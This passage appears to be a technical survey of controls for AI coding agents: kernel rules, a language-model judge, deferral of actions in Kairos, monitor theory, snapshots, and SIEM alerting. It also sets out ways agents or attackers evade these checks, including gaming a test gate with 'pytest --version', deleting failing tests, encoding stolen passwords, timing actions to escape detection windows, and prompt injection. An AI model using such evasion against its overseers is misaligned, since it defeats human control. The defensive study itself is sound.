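ActPlane uses the same kind of stored state for rules about sequence. Suppose the login project runs its tests with a program called `pytest`. The commit rule mentioned earlier, adapted to this project, would be:

```
rule tests-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
  unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
  because "Run the tests, then commit."
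```

`AGENT` is a label that ActPlane gives to the agent's process and passes on to everything it starts. The `unless` clause works like a gate:

1. The agent edits `login.py`. The gate is closed, so an attempt to commit would end the `git` process.
2. The agent runs `pytest`, which finishes with exit code 0. The gate opens.
3. The agent edits `login.py` again. This matches the `since` clause, and the gate closes.
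4. The agent tries to commit. ActPlane kills `git` and sends the agent the message in the last line.

Without `since`, one successful test run would allow commits for the rest of the session. Without `exits 0`, a failed run would allow them too. The kernel code updates the state at each event, so it doesn't have to search a log when the agent tries to commit.

The rule checks less than the developer asked for. It only requires a program called `pytest` to end successfully, so an agent could satisfy it by running `pytest --version`, which prints a version number and runs no tests. An agent could also delete a failing test. The rule would catch an agent that forgot to run the tests, but an agent trying to get around it could do so easily. It also would not detect anything wrong in the test-script example, where the tests pass.

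### A language model as judge

AgentBouncer supplies the missing context at the moment of decision. It gives a language model the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for making it, and the operation that awaits approval. The model has to consider whether the operation is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. Joos and Pradel combine the two judgements as follows:

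- Refuse an unsafe operation, however necessary it appears.
- Allow a safe operation that the task clearly needs.
- In between, require more certainty about safety the less necessary the operation appears.

The last instruction lets an agent explore, for example by writing a short script to a temporary directory to try out an idea. The write is allowed because it is plainly harmless, even if nobody can yet tell whether the task needs it. The first instruction rules out deleting the system's file of group passwords.

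In the test-script example, the model would be told that the user wants a login bug fixed, that the agent is running the tests, and that a program is trying to read cloud credentials. It is instructed to refuse access to credential files unless the task explicitly requires them, so it should refuse. For a deployment task, it could allow the same read.

Asking a model about every operation would be far too slow. AgentBouncer first reduces each operation to a request with three parts: the kind of operation, the file or web address concerned, and, for files, whether the access is a read or a write. It then takes the first answer it finds:

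1. If the model has already judged an identical request during this run, reuse that answer.
2. If the preset profile covers the request, apply the profile.
3. If the model has already approved the same kind of access to a whole directory or group of web addresses that includes this one, allow the request.
4. Otherwise, ask the model and store its answer. If it approves, it may also name a wider directory where everything is equally safe, which adds an entry for step 3.

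The default profile has 60 entries, all of which allow actions such as running the system's own programs or reading its shared libraries. Users can add entries that refuse actions, and these override entries that allow them. In runs without an attack, AgentBouncer made about 28,000 decisions per task. The profile settled 96.7 percent of them and stored answers settled 3.3 percent, leaving fewer than eight per task for the model.

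#### What a fixed rule has that a model lacks

With a language model making the hardest decisions, AgentBouncer cut the share of successful attacks from 99 to 11 percent and left the agent able to do its work. But using a model for those decisions loses some useful properties of a fixed rule.

Controls differ in how predictable their decisions are. Zheng and colleagues tested several controls on 190 recorded agent sessions, first with one language model and then with another. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the two sets of results agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A filter that asked a language model about each tool call scored 0.59, while fixed patterns scored 0.92 and ActPlane 0.85. The agent under test and the model that scored the outcomes also changed, which may have affected these scores. Even so, the filter's results depended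 far more on the choice of model than those of the other two controls.

An attacker can also persuade a model to allow an action it should refuse. AgentBouncer never shows its judge the output of tools, so text on a web page cannot reach the judge directly, but an attacker can still influence the task description, the tool call or the agent's stated reason. Attacks with a false justification in the task description succeeded 14 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for other attacks, though mostly in cases where the operation wasn't clearly harmful. It is also impossible to verify a language model as Anderson's third requirement demands. Joos and Pradel claim no formal guarantees and recommend ordinary access restrictions alongside their system.

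Storing the answers also causes errors. In one run, the model let a search command read a file about the processor and extended its approval to all of `/sys`, a large directory of kernel information and settings. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting there without another check. The setting was harmless, and stored answers accounted for only 2 of the 340 attacks in the evaluation.

A more serious problem is that the model judges whether an operation suits the current tool call, but the stored request doesn't include the tool call or the program that made the request. Suppose the user asks the agent to fix the login bug and then deploy the project, and the model allows the deployment tool to read the cloud credentials. If the agent then runs the tests again, the helper file makes an identical request and gets the approval meant for the deployment tool. AgentBouncer would still examine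 the upload's destination and contents separately, so the theft could fail at that point.

### What the kernel can decide on its own

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes an open specification for products that control agents' actions. It classifies actions by how a control should decide on them. Some are always forbidden, such as deleting a production database. Others are normally allowed but should be refused in some contexts, such as emailing an outside address just after reading customers' personal data. Others are normally refused but should be allowed in some contexts, such as deleting records when the user has asked the agent to clean up test data. The specification also lets a control defer an action when it has too little information to decide.

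According to Errico, eBPF and LSM hooks alone can enforce only the ban on forbidden actions. The kernel handles calls such as `open` and `connect`, which contain neither the user's request nor the meaning of the action. The specification rates kernel support for the second class as "weak" and states that, without information from the application, the kernel cannot tell whether an agent is sending data out after reading sensitive files. It therefore bars vendors from claiming conformance for a product that relies on kernel monitoring alone, and recommends using kernel hooks to back up a control that can access the agent's session.

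ContractWarden is a counterexample to the claim about sensitive files. Its kernel control lets a process read a `no_egress` file and lets other processes use the network, but doesn't let one process do both. ActPlane's labels can express the same restriction. Lu and colleagues also write it as a formal rule that an agent may never write to an outgoing socket after reading a sensitive file, though they report no test of it. The commit rule shows that a kernel control can also base permission on what happened earlier. So a kernel control can use the history of operations, which is part of what Errico calls context, if it stores that history.

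These systems still depend on someone outside the kernel to mark sensitive files beforehand, and their restrictions are much coarser than those in the specification. In the specification's email example, sending a message to a colleague is fine, but sending one to an outside partner is a breach. Both messages may leave the machine through the same encrypted connection to the same mail server, so a kernel hook would block both with a `no_egress` label and allow both without it.

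The claim holds up better for actions that are right only because the user asked for them. No sequence of system calls shows that a user said "clean up my test data". AgentBouncer can take such a request into account only because the harness passes the task to a language model outside the kernel. The kernel itself only intercepts the operation and carries out the verdict.

That information can also be available before the agent starts. In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues had a language model write kernel rules in advance from the descriptions of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. It produced rules for 303 tasks. The descriptions of the other 58 named no file, command or other system action that a rule could apply to.

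## Holding an action until its consequences are clearer

Sometimes the information needed to judge an action becomes available only after the agent has continued working. Hempel and colleagues give the example of a Git hook, a script that the version-control program Git runs automatically at a set moment, such as before each commit. (Git hooks are unrelated to kernel hooks.) An agent setting up a code repository for a user, Alice, follows a guide by an attacker, Eve, which tells it to install a pre-commit hook.

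Installing the hook is an ordinary file write. Many projects use such hooks to check code, so a control that refused them all would break legitimate work. If the control allows the write, the hook runs at the next commit and tries to send Alice's private key to Eve. The control can still refuse that connection, but the hook stays in the repository and will run again. A control that can only allow or refuse has to decide on the write before the hook runs, when there is not yet any evidence against it.

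Hempel and colleagues' system, Kairos, keeps the new hook in a private copy of the repository, lets the agent continue, and decides later what to do with the hook. The theory behind this approach is older than coding agents.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when the next step would break a policy. He treats a run of the program as a sequence of steps. A policy is a property if one can judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs. A safety property is a property that forbids some "bad thing". Once the bad thing has happened, nothing the program does later can make the run acceptable. Writing P(σ) for "run σ obeys the policy", P is a safety property if:

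for every σ that breaks P, some finite beginning σ′ of σ exists such that every run starting with σ′ also breaks P

"Send nothing after reading a file" is a safety property that a monitor can enforce with two states, "no file read" and "file read". The monitor starts in the first state and moves to the second when the program first reads a file. After that, it terminates the program if the program tries to send anything. ContractWarden's `no_egress` treatment applies much the same rule to listed files.

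Schneider proves that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, because they have no information about the program's future steps. Suppose a run is unacceptable if it ends now but would become acceptable after one more step. The program might stop before taking that step, so the monitor has to forbid the unfinished run, and with it every acceptable run that begins the same way. One of Schneider's examples is a guarantee that customers who pay receive the service. A run violates this policy between payment and delivery. A monitor can block everything the seller does except delivery, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

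Replacing termination with an error message doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies, so a kernel control that returns `EPERM` has the same limit. Some safety properties also can't be enforced. For example, a monitor cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because it cannot stop time from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

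Alice might want a policy that a hook may enter her repository only after it has proved harmless. This isn't a safety property, because writing the hook on its own breaks the policy, but a harmless trial run afterwards would repair the violation. A control that can only allow or refuse actions would need a stricter policy, such as banning all hooks from outside guides. Schneider notes that this substitution is always possible but may forbid acceptable runs.

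### What suppressing and releasing actions adds

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) models monitors that can change a program's stream of actions. A truncation automaton, like Schneider's monitors, can only stop the program. An edit automaton can also suppress or insert actions, so it can hold an action by suppressing it, storing it and inserting it later, while the program continues as if the action had succeeded.

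The researchers require such a monitor to be sound, meaning that only behaviour that complies with the policy is visible outside the system. It must also be transparent, so it must preserve the meaning of any run that was already acceptable.

In one example, a market requires anyone who takes *n* apples to pay for *n* apples, either before or after taking them. When a customer takes three apples, the edit automaton holds the action so that it isn't visible outside the system. If the customer then pays for three, the automaton releases both actions together. If the customer does something else first, it issues a warning and cancels the transaction. A truncation automaton cannot enforce this policy. If it lets the customer take the apples, the customer may leave without paying, and if it stops the customer there, an honest customer never gets the chance to pay.

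For programs that eventually finish, an edit automaton can enforce any property that a computer can check. It holds the program's actions until the sequence so far is acceptable, then releases them. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended the result to programs that may run forever, showing that edit automata can enforce what the paper calls infinite renewal properties. Under these properties, an acceptable endless run keeps returning to points where the sequence so far is acceptable.

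The policy "close every file you open" can fail this test. A program that always opens the next file before closing the previous one may eventually close each file, but after it starts it always has at least one file open, so the monitor would have to hold the program's actions forever.

Holding also loses its advantage if the program needs the result of each action before it can take the next. The monitor must then release each action as it arrives. Ligatti and colleagues prove that under this condition even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties, provided the program may attempt its actions in any order.

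### How Kairos decides

Kairos puts these ideas into practice at the edge of a virtual machine. A person writes a policy that declares which sources are trusted, which data is sensitive and which destinations may receive it. For each file change or network request that would leave the machine, the policy then asks three questions:

1. Does an explicit rule forbid it? If so, Kairos refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer it, such as the recipient or the command to run, come from a trusted source?
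3. May the data it carries go to its destination?

Kairos releases the action if no rule forbids it and the last two answers are yes. Otherwise, Kairos defers it. For example, Kairos releases a request that carries only public data to an address named in the user's task, but defers the same request if the address came from an email.

Kairos cannot follow a value through the language model, so it compares text. It treats a value as trusted if it matches one from a trusted source, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization, and it searches outgoing data for pieces of sensitive files. An agent that encodes a password before sending it would defeat this search. When Hempel and colleagues assess these decisions, they therefore assume that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise values.

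What deferral involves depends on the action:

- **File changes.** Kairos stages them in a separate layer on top of the user's directory. The agent works with the combined view, while the real directory stays unchanged.
- **Requests whose answer the agent doesn't need.** Kairos holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
- **Requests whose answer the agent needs.** Kairos has to decide before sending the request, because the agent cannot continue without the answer.

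The prototype sorts web requests by their method. It treats `GET` requests, which normally fetch something, as needing a response, and holds requests with methods that change something on the server. This is an approximation, since some services also use `POST` for searches.

In the example with Alice's repository, Kairos works as follows:

1. The agent writes the hook. The instruction came from an untrusted guide, so Kairos defers the write and stages it.
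2. The agent continues. Kairos groups its later changes with the hook, so that it can apply or discard them together.
3. The agent commits, and Git runs the hook. The hook tries to send Alice's key to Eve, and the policy refuses the request.
4. A judge, which can be a language model or a person, reviews the deferred write in the light of the task and everything that has happened since. It rejects the hook.
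5. Kairos discards the hook and tells the agent which actions did not take effect and that it should continue with the rest of the task.

The notice in the last step is needed because Kairos cannot edit the agent's context, which may still contain a reply reporting that a discarded action succeeded.

By default, the judge is a separate language model without tools. It can release actions that the policy has deferred, but it cannot overturn a refusal. If the judge fails or gives an unreadable answer, Kairos refuses the action. The judge's input includes the source of each value, such as a particular file, but not the label "untrusted", because language models tend to treat that label as a verdict.

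In the test-script attack, the policy wouldn't list the server receiving the credentials, so Kairos would defer the upload. If the upload used `POST`, the helper file would receive a false report of success. The judge would then see that a request to fix a login bug had led to an upload to an unknown server.

Waiting exposes only the consequences that appear before the prototype must settle the held changes. The prototype's file system allows only one writable layer, so it can keep only one group of held changes open at a time. It must settle that group before it holds anything else, before the agent sends a state-changing request, and at the end of the task. If the agent installed Eve's hook and then posted a message before committing, the judge would have to decide before the hook had run. Eve could also write a hook that does nothing harmful in its first ten runs.

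### What Kairos guarantees

Hempel and colleagues claim three guarantees of confinement, even for a fully hostile agent:

1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.
2. Nothing becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it.
3. A refused effect never becomes visible outside.

These guarantees depend on three assumptions. The channels that Kairos monitors must be the only ways out of the virtual machine. The host computer, the isolation layer and the monitor must work correctly. The company that runs the language model must not cooperate with the attacker, because Kairos logs the agent's traffic to that company but never holds it. The guarantees also do not cover covert channels, such as signalling through the timing of permitted requests, or harm caused by the text of the agent's answer.

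None of the guarantees prevents a wrong decision. If the judge approves Eve's hook, all three still hold.

### How well the decisions worked in tests

AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for injected instructions, simulates four groups of applications, such as banking and workplace tools. It has 97 user tasks and 629 cases in which the agent reads an attacker's instructions. The researchers also used AgentDyn, whose open-ended tasks require the agent to plan as it learns more, and AutoDojo, in which a language model rewrites each attack over six rounds to get past the defence.

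| Benchmark and measure | No defence | Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: successful attacks | 47.0% | 2.7% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | 59.8% | 69.5% |
| AgentDyn: successful attacks | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack | 55.5% | 37.1% |
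| AutoDojo: successful attacks | 52.4% | 8.8% |
| AutoDojo: tasks completed without attack | 66.7% | 65.3% |

Kairos stopped most attacks on all three benchmarks and had little downside when there was no attack. The small gain on AgentDojo, from 82.7 to 85.1 percent, could easily be due to chance, since the researchers ran each configuration only once. The figures for undefended agents on AgentDyn and AutoDojo come from the benchmarks' own publications.

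Other defences tested on AgentDojo let more attacks succeed or completed fewer tasks. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside content, let 0.2 percent of attacks succeed but completed 38.0 percent of tasks when there was no attack. Progent, which has a language model write rules for tool calls, completed 78.2 percent and let 11.5 percent of attacks succeed.

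Holding actions reduced task completion more on AgentDyn, where later steps often depend on earlier ones. Under attack, tasks that had to continue past one held action kept 90 percent of their completion rate, while those that continued past two or more kept 62 percent. Delays can add up because the judge's approval covers only one action, so if the agent uses the same untrusted value again, Kairos defers that action too.

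The attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document. The judge mistook the attacker's instructions in the document for the user's own. AutoDojo's attacker could observe only whether each attempt worked. A real attacker might do better with full knowledge of the policy and the judge, which the researchers' threat model assumes.

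To measure what deferral contributes, the researchers also tested a strict version that refuses everything Kairos would normally defer. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate stayed within normal variation between runs, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of tasks when no attack was present. The policy therefore provided most of the measured security, and deferral with a judge allowed the agent to complete tasks that strict refusal had blocked. The experiment removed the waiting and the judge together, so it doesn't show how much waiting helps. A judge that decided every case immediately might have allowed many of the same tasks.

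The benchmarks also simulate their applications, so the researchers ran these tests through an adapter instead of in the virtual machine. Kairos therefore received named tool calls, which are easier to interpret than the file operations and web requests it would handle in use. None of the benchmarks includes an attack made up of steps that each look legitimate. The results are good evidence that the policy and judge can recognise injected instructions, but the benchmarks don't test the situation that Eve's hook illustrates.

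### Undoing changes afterwards

Sandboxes for coding agents often do the opposite. They let an action change the sandbox, then restore an earlier copy, or snapshot, if something goes wrong.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that runs read-only commands, blocks destructive ones such as `rm -rf /`, and takes a snapshot of the project before any other command. The sandbox restores the snapshot if the command ends with an error code and keeps the changes if it ends with code 0. All 80 trials went as intended, including 20 in which a command failed and the sandbox had to undo the command's changes.

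This works well for an installation that breaks halfway, but an exit code is poor evidence of safety. The malicious test script returns 0, so the sandbox would keep all the script's changes. Eve's hook would also survive if the command that installed it succeeded. Kairos bases its decision on where the values came from and what happened next, which are better signs of an attack.

Restoring a snapshot of files can also leave running programs out of sync with those files. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), a sandbox's state includes both its files and the memory of its processes, but many agent frameworks restore only the files. A test server might then keep running with settings from a file that no longer exists. Snapshots of a whole virtual machine's memory capture the processes, but *DeltaBox* reports that each takes 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds, compared with 10 to 100 milliseconds for a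 disk snapshot.

Kairos doesn't restore process memory either. After Kairos discards a hook, a program inside the virtual machine may still have the hook's code loaded, but anything the program tries to send out must pass the monitor.

Snapshots need not slow an agent much. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot after every tool call so that a user can go back to an earlier point. It added 1 percent to the running time on nine recorded system-administration tasks, compared with 20 percent for full snapshots. On 16 build and configuration tasks, it added less than 3 percent, compared with 59 percent. Yan copies the entire project folder instead and reports an overhead of 14.5 percent, but the paper's timings for one installation, 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 with it, give 39 percent. Kairos adds about two milliseconds to each file operation.

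Even a fast, complete snapshot covers only what is inside the sandbox. Yan points out that restoring files cannot "un-send" a web request.

### The point of no return

Every action has a point after which nobody can undo its effect. A control that holds actions has to allow or block each one before that point, so how long it can wait depends on the action.

| Action | Point of no return | What a control can do first |
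|---|---|---|
| Changing a project file | When the change reaches the real directory and other programs or people use it | Stage it in a copy |
| Sending a status report | When the request leaves the machine | Hold it and give the agent a stand-in reply |
| Fetching a web page | When the request leaves, because the address itself can carry stolen data | Decide at once |
| Sending an email | When the message leaves for the recipient | Hold it until the agent needs an answer |
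| Making a payment | When the payment service accepts the order | Hold it until the agent needs confirmation |

Ligatti and colleagues explain that email is difficult to hold because a monitor can simulate sending a message but cannot produce the recipient's reply. If the agent needs the reply, the monitor has to send the message, and it cannot take the message back if the agent then misuses the reply. Payments pose a similar problem when the next step needs a genuine receipt.

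For some outside actions, a second action can repair part of the damage. Yan proposes pairing each action with one that reverses it, so that if an agent starts a cloud server and a later check fails, the sandbox shuts the server down. The customer may still have to pay for the time it ran. A refund can return the money from a mistaken payment, but sending a correction after a confidential email cannot undo the disclosure.

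Waiting can also change what an action does. An order to buy shares may execute at a different price ten minutes later, and the last seat may sell while a booking is held. Ligatti and colleagues therefore include actions whose effect depends on time among those a monitor cannot safely hold.

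## How logging and alerting work after the fact

If the control in the test-script example only records events, the credential theft succeeds and the agent reports that it has fixed the login bug. The recorded events have to pass through several more programs and, usually, a person before anyone learns of the theft.

### From an event to a response

Suppose a company collects kernel events from its developers' machines. News of the theft would travel in six stages:

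1. An eBPF program notes that Python opened the credentials file and connected to a server. It puts both events in a ring buffer, an area of memory that a monitoring program in user space reads continuously. The harness separately logs one successful tool call.
2. The monitoring program adds details, such as the machine's name and the parent process, and forwards the events to the SIEM.
3. The SIEM applies its rules. One rule might raise an alert if a process started by an agent opens a credentials file and a process in the same tree connects to an unapproved address within five minutes.
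4. The SIEM puts the alert in a queue, often after merging it with similar ones.
5. An analyst checks what else the process did and whether the developer was deploying anything, then closes the alert or escalates it.
6. Someone isolates the machine, stops the agent and cancels the credentials.

The ring buffer has a fixed size, so a build that starts thousands of processes can produce events faster than the monitoring program reads them, and some are lost. *Agent-Warden* lists event loss among the known problems of system auditing. Collection can also lose the details that connect events. If a connection's record leaves out the parent process, the rule in step 3 cannot link the connection to an agent. Storing everything doesn't solve this by itself. In *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, Crowley (2025) found that 42 percent of surveyed security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's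 systems, put all incoming data into a SIEM, often without a plan for retrieving or managing it.

A rule can miss the theft because its author guessed wrong about timing, and the helper file can exploit that by waiting six minutes before it connects. A rule can also fail because someone has added an exception. If a deployment tool written in Python keeps setting off the alert, an engineer might exempt all Python programs, including the helper file. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) argues that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

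*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured the trade-off between false alerts and missed attacks in a simulation of a large company's systems, with 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack. Silencing correlation rules wherever they fired on harmless activity cut false alerts from 4,310 a day to 62. This tuning reduced the share of attacks found only from 69 to 60 percent, but it reduced detection by two thirds for attack types that Canale wrote afterwards.

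Merging alerts can remove information that investigators need. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied four years of network alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. When an attacker scanned many machines, the monitoring software wrote one summary alert and left out the list of targets. The researchers searched separate connection logs, which the centre keeps for only two years, and raised the number of identified victim addresses from 18,115 to 69,356.

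Triage can take longer than all the automatic stages together. In November 2021, an attacker got into one of the centre's servers at 03:42 through a database account with no password. The break-in raised no alert until 03:44, when the server began scanning outside machines. An analyst recognised the attack and blocked the server at 07:11, after it had set off about 1,100 alerts. Whether such a delay matters depends on how quickly the attacker does harm.

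### Joining the model's words to system events

An analyst investigating an agent needs to know what it did and why. AgentSight, a monitoring system by Zheng and colleagues, collects evidence of both without changing the agent's code.

Agents usually encrypt their traffic with the model's provider. AgentSight attaches probes to the functions `SSL_read` and `SSL_write` in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, where the text is still, or once again, readable. Other eBPF programs record process starts, file opens and connections, and discard events from unrelated processes inside the kernel. AgentSight then links the model's replies to system events using three clues:

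- **Process ancestry.** AgentSight keeps a tree of every process that descends from the agent.
- **Timing.** It looks for events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply.
- **Matching arguments.** It looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the reply in later system calls.

In the test-script example, argument matching would link the model's reply to the start of `run_tests.sh`. It would not link the reply to the theft, because the reply contains neither the path of the credentials file nor the server's address. If Python takes two seconds to load the tests, the theft also falls outside the time window, and only ancestry would connect it to the agent. The missing match could still help an analyst, because it suggests that the model never asked for the upload.

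A second language model reads the joined trace. AgentSight instructs it to act as a security analyst, and it returns an explanation and a confidence score. Zheng and colleagues describe three case studies:

- **An injected instruction.** In the web-page attack with the 521-event trace described earlier, the second model gave a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.
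- **A retry loop.** A research agent called a web search tool with incorrect arguments, received an error and repeated the same call. AgentSight noticed the unusual use of resources, and the second model identified the repeated error as the cause.
- **Six agents on one project.** After merging, the trace contained 3,153 events. It revealed that agents were waiting for each other and retrying because they were competing for locked files. The researchers concluded that clearer division of the work could save time and model usage.

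The retry loop and the locked files involved no attacker, and a rule against forbidden operations would not have caught either one. But these are only demonstrations, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often AgentSight links the wrong events, misses an attack or raises an alert about a harmless session.

### Following influence through files

Process ancestry loses the trail when an agent writes a file and an unrelated program reads it later. Agent-Warden addresses this gap by marking processes and files that the agent's work may have influenced. The marks spread much like ContractWarden's labels, under four rules:

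1. A new process inherits its parent's mark.
2. A file receives the mark of any process that successfully writes to it. Renaming the file doesn't remove the mark.
3. A process receives the mark of any file that it successfully reads.
4. When a marked process ends, its parent receives the mark.

*Agent-Warden* also states the rules as an equation. Let τ be a row of bits, one for each process and file, where 1 means "marked". For an event at time *t*, the matrix C has a single 1, in the row of the event's source and the column of its destination. Then:

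τ(*t* + 1) = τ(*t*) ∨ (τ(*t*) ⊗ C(*t*))

Here ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition. An event marks its destination if its source is marked, and no event clears a mark. In practice, the kernel code updates only the process or file involved and sends a record of the link to a user-space program that builds the graph.

The researchers tested the rules with a staged sequence of events. An agent started a script, which wrote a temporary file and had it renamed `target_cpuinfo`. A separate monitoring script on the same machine, which the agent had not started, then ran the program `cat` to read the renamed file. Agent-Warden followed the mark from the agent to the first script, then through the file to `cat`, and finally, under the fourth rule, to the monitoring script.

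The researchers also traced the agent with Langfuse, a tool that records model calls and tool use inside an application. The trace contained the agent's steps but nothing the monitoring script did, so it didn't connect the script's later write to `monitor.log` with the agent. Langfuse can link separate programs if their developers make them pass a shared identifier, but an ordinary file doesn't carry one.

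Agent-Warden recovered the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two storage designs and two types of processor. The researchers knew the correct chain beforehand, so the test shows the rules work as written. It doesn't measure how many unrelated programs would pick up marks on a busy machine. The fourth rule is especially broad, because it marks a parent that may never have used its child's output. If the original parent has already exited, the mark may go to systemd, the program that starts most services on many Linux machines. Every service systemd later starts would then inherit the mark.

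Agent-Warden also doesn't track network connections, so the upload in the test-script example would be missing from its graph. Its file marks disappear when the machine restarts, and may disappear earlier if memory runs short.

### What a stored record makes possible

An unnecessary mark in Agent-Warden adds a misleading line to a graph, whereas an unnecessary `no_egress` label in ContractWarden can cut a program off from the network. Recording slows the agent a little, but the agent never has to wait for a verdict and never fails because a verdict was wrong. A security team can therefore monitor behaviour that it couldn't forbid without blocking too much innocent activity.

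A SIEM can also combine weak evidence. In one of Canale's methods, each suspicious signal has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and raises the risk score *r* of the account or machine concerned:

*r* ← 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

Suppose reading credentials and contacting a new server each have a weight of 0.5. The first signal raises the risk score from 0 to 0.5, and the second raises it to 0.75, above the alert threshold of 0.7. Neither signal alone would have raised an alert. The score halves every six hours, so if the connection came six hours after the read, the score would reach only 0.625. An attacker can therefore avoid an alert by waiting between actions. A slower decay would make this harder, but it would also keep old, innocent signals in the score for longer.

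The same method can join events from different machines. An attacker might steal a login session on a laptop, use it to access a production server, and read customer data there. Each step is recorded in a different log. Canale let each signal also raise the risk assigned to linked accounts, devices and services. With the same signals and a limit of ten false alerts a day, this increased the share of multi-system attacks found from 62 to 81 percent.

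The simulation favours this approach because every system in it keeps logs and the identifiers match. Real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory come from a single source and have no such links. On those records, Canale's methods found the activity of a team of simulated attackers only once within the same limit.

An agent can do harm using only permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records might read them one by one until it has copied the whole table. The simulated detection system missed such thefts until Canale added a record of how much each account normally reads from each table at each hour. A kernel control can also count reads, but it would need a limit set in advance, and its count would not include reads the same account made from other machines.

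Analysts can also re-examine old events when they get new information. After the database break-in, Yang and colleagues searched a year of connection logs for the attacker's address and found that it had scanned the centre's network on five days about a month earlier. The scans had raised five alerts, but these were too weak to attract attention at the time. Likewise, a team that learns of the helper file's server a month after the theft can search its logs for every other machine that contacted that server.

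### Why most alerts are false

The difficulty is that harmful events are very rare among ordinary ones. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that a detector can be highly accurate and still produce mostly false alerts. Write I for an intrusive event and A for an alert. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alert is real is:

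P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I)]

P(I) is the base rate, the share of all events that are intrusive. P(A | I) is the detection rate, and P(A | not I) is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that set off an alert.

Suppose a company records a million events a day, ten of them harmful. The first row below describes a detector that catches 90 percent of harmful events and has a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. The other rows change one figure at a time.

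| Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | about 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

Cutting the false alarm rate to one in 100,000 makes nearly half of the alerts real, while perfect detection hardly raises that share. Axelsson reached a similar figure for a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. He doubted that any detector could achieve a rate that low while still catching at least half of the intrusions. He also expected frequent false alarms to teach staff to ignore all alarms. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the problem remains and that it is still unclear how low the rate has to be.

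Agents can reach a million events quickly. At AgentBouncer's rate of about 28,000 decisions per task, 36 tasks would be enough.

The calculation treats every event separately, so it somewhat overstates the problem. The ten harmful events may belong to one attack, and an analyst needs only one good alert to find it. The thousand false alerts may also have a few common causes that a team can deal with together. Combining signals before raising an alert takes advantage of both facts. In Canale's simulation, simple rules that matched single events found 73 percent of attacks with 4,640 false alerts a day, while the best combination of tuned rules and linked risk scores found 71 percent with 19 false alerts a day.

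### How many alerts analysts receive

The measurements by Yang and colleagues are the best evidence from a working SOC, because they come from its own records and from reports on confirmed attacks. From December 2020 to July 2022, the centre's network monitor raised about 25,000 alerts a day. The researchers traced them to these causes:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
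| Attack that failed | 27% |
| Correct match on legitimate activity | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The successful attacks produced 1,114 alerts. Nearly all of these seem to come from the database break-in, so the successful attacks' share of all alerts would have been far smaller with a quieter attacker. The network alerts also didn't help with 4 of the 11 successful attacks the researchers examined.

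Software handled 45 percent of the alerts. That left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine, or about 1,500 each. At one minute per alert, each person would have needed 25 hours a day.

The researchers call correct matches on legitimate activity "benign triggers". In *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, analysts likewise attributed most of their false alerts to benign triggers. A deployment tool that reads cloud credentials would be a benign trigger for the rule in the test-script example. The rule has matched what its author described, so correcting its wording won't help. The analyst needs to know what the user asked for, which AgentSight can supply if it has captured the agent's traffic.

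The centre discovered 66 percent of successful attacks on the day they began. Discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning, although more attacks began outside working hours. Investigations of the 28 attacks with usable dates took 53 days on average. These figures come from one research network with unusually open access, and mostly predate coding agents.

Surveys suggest that the load is a wider problem. Crowley (2025) found that SOCs most commonly had two to ten people. Lemon (2025), in the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*, reports that false positives remain the leading operational burden.

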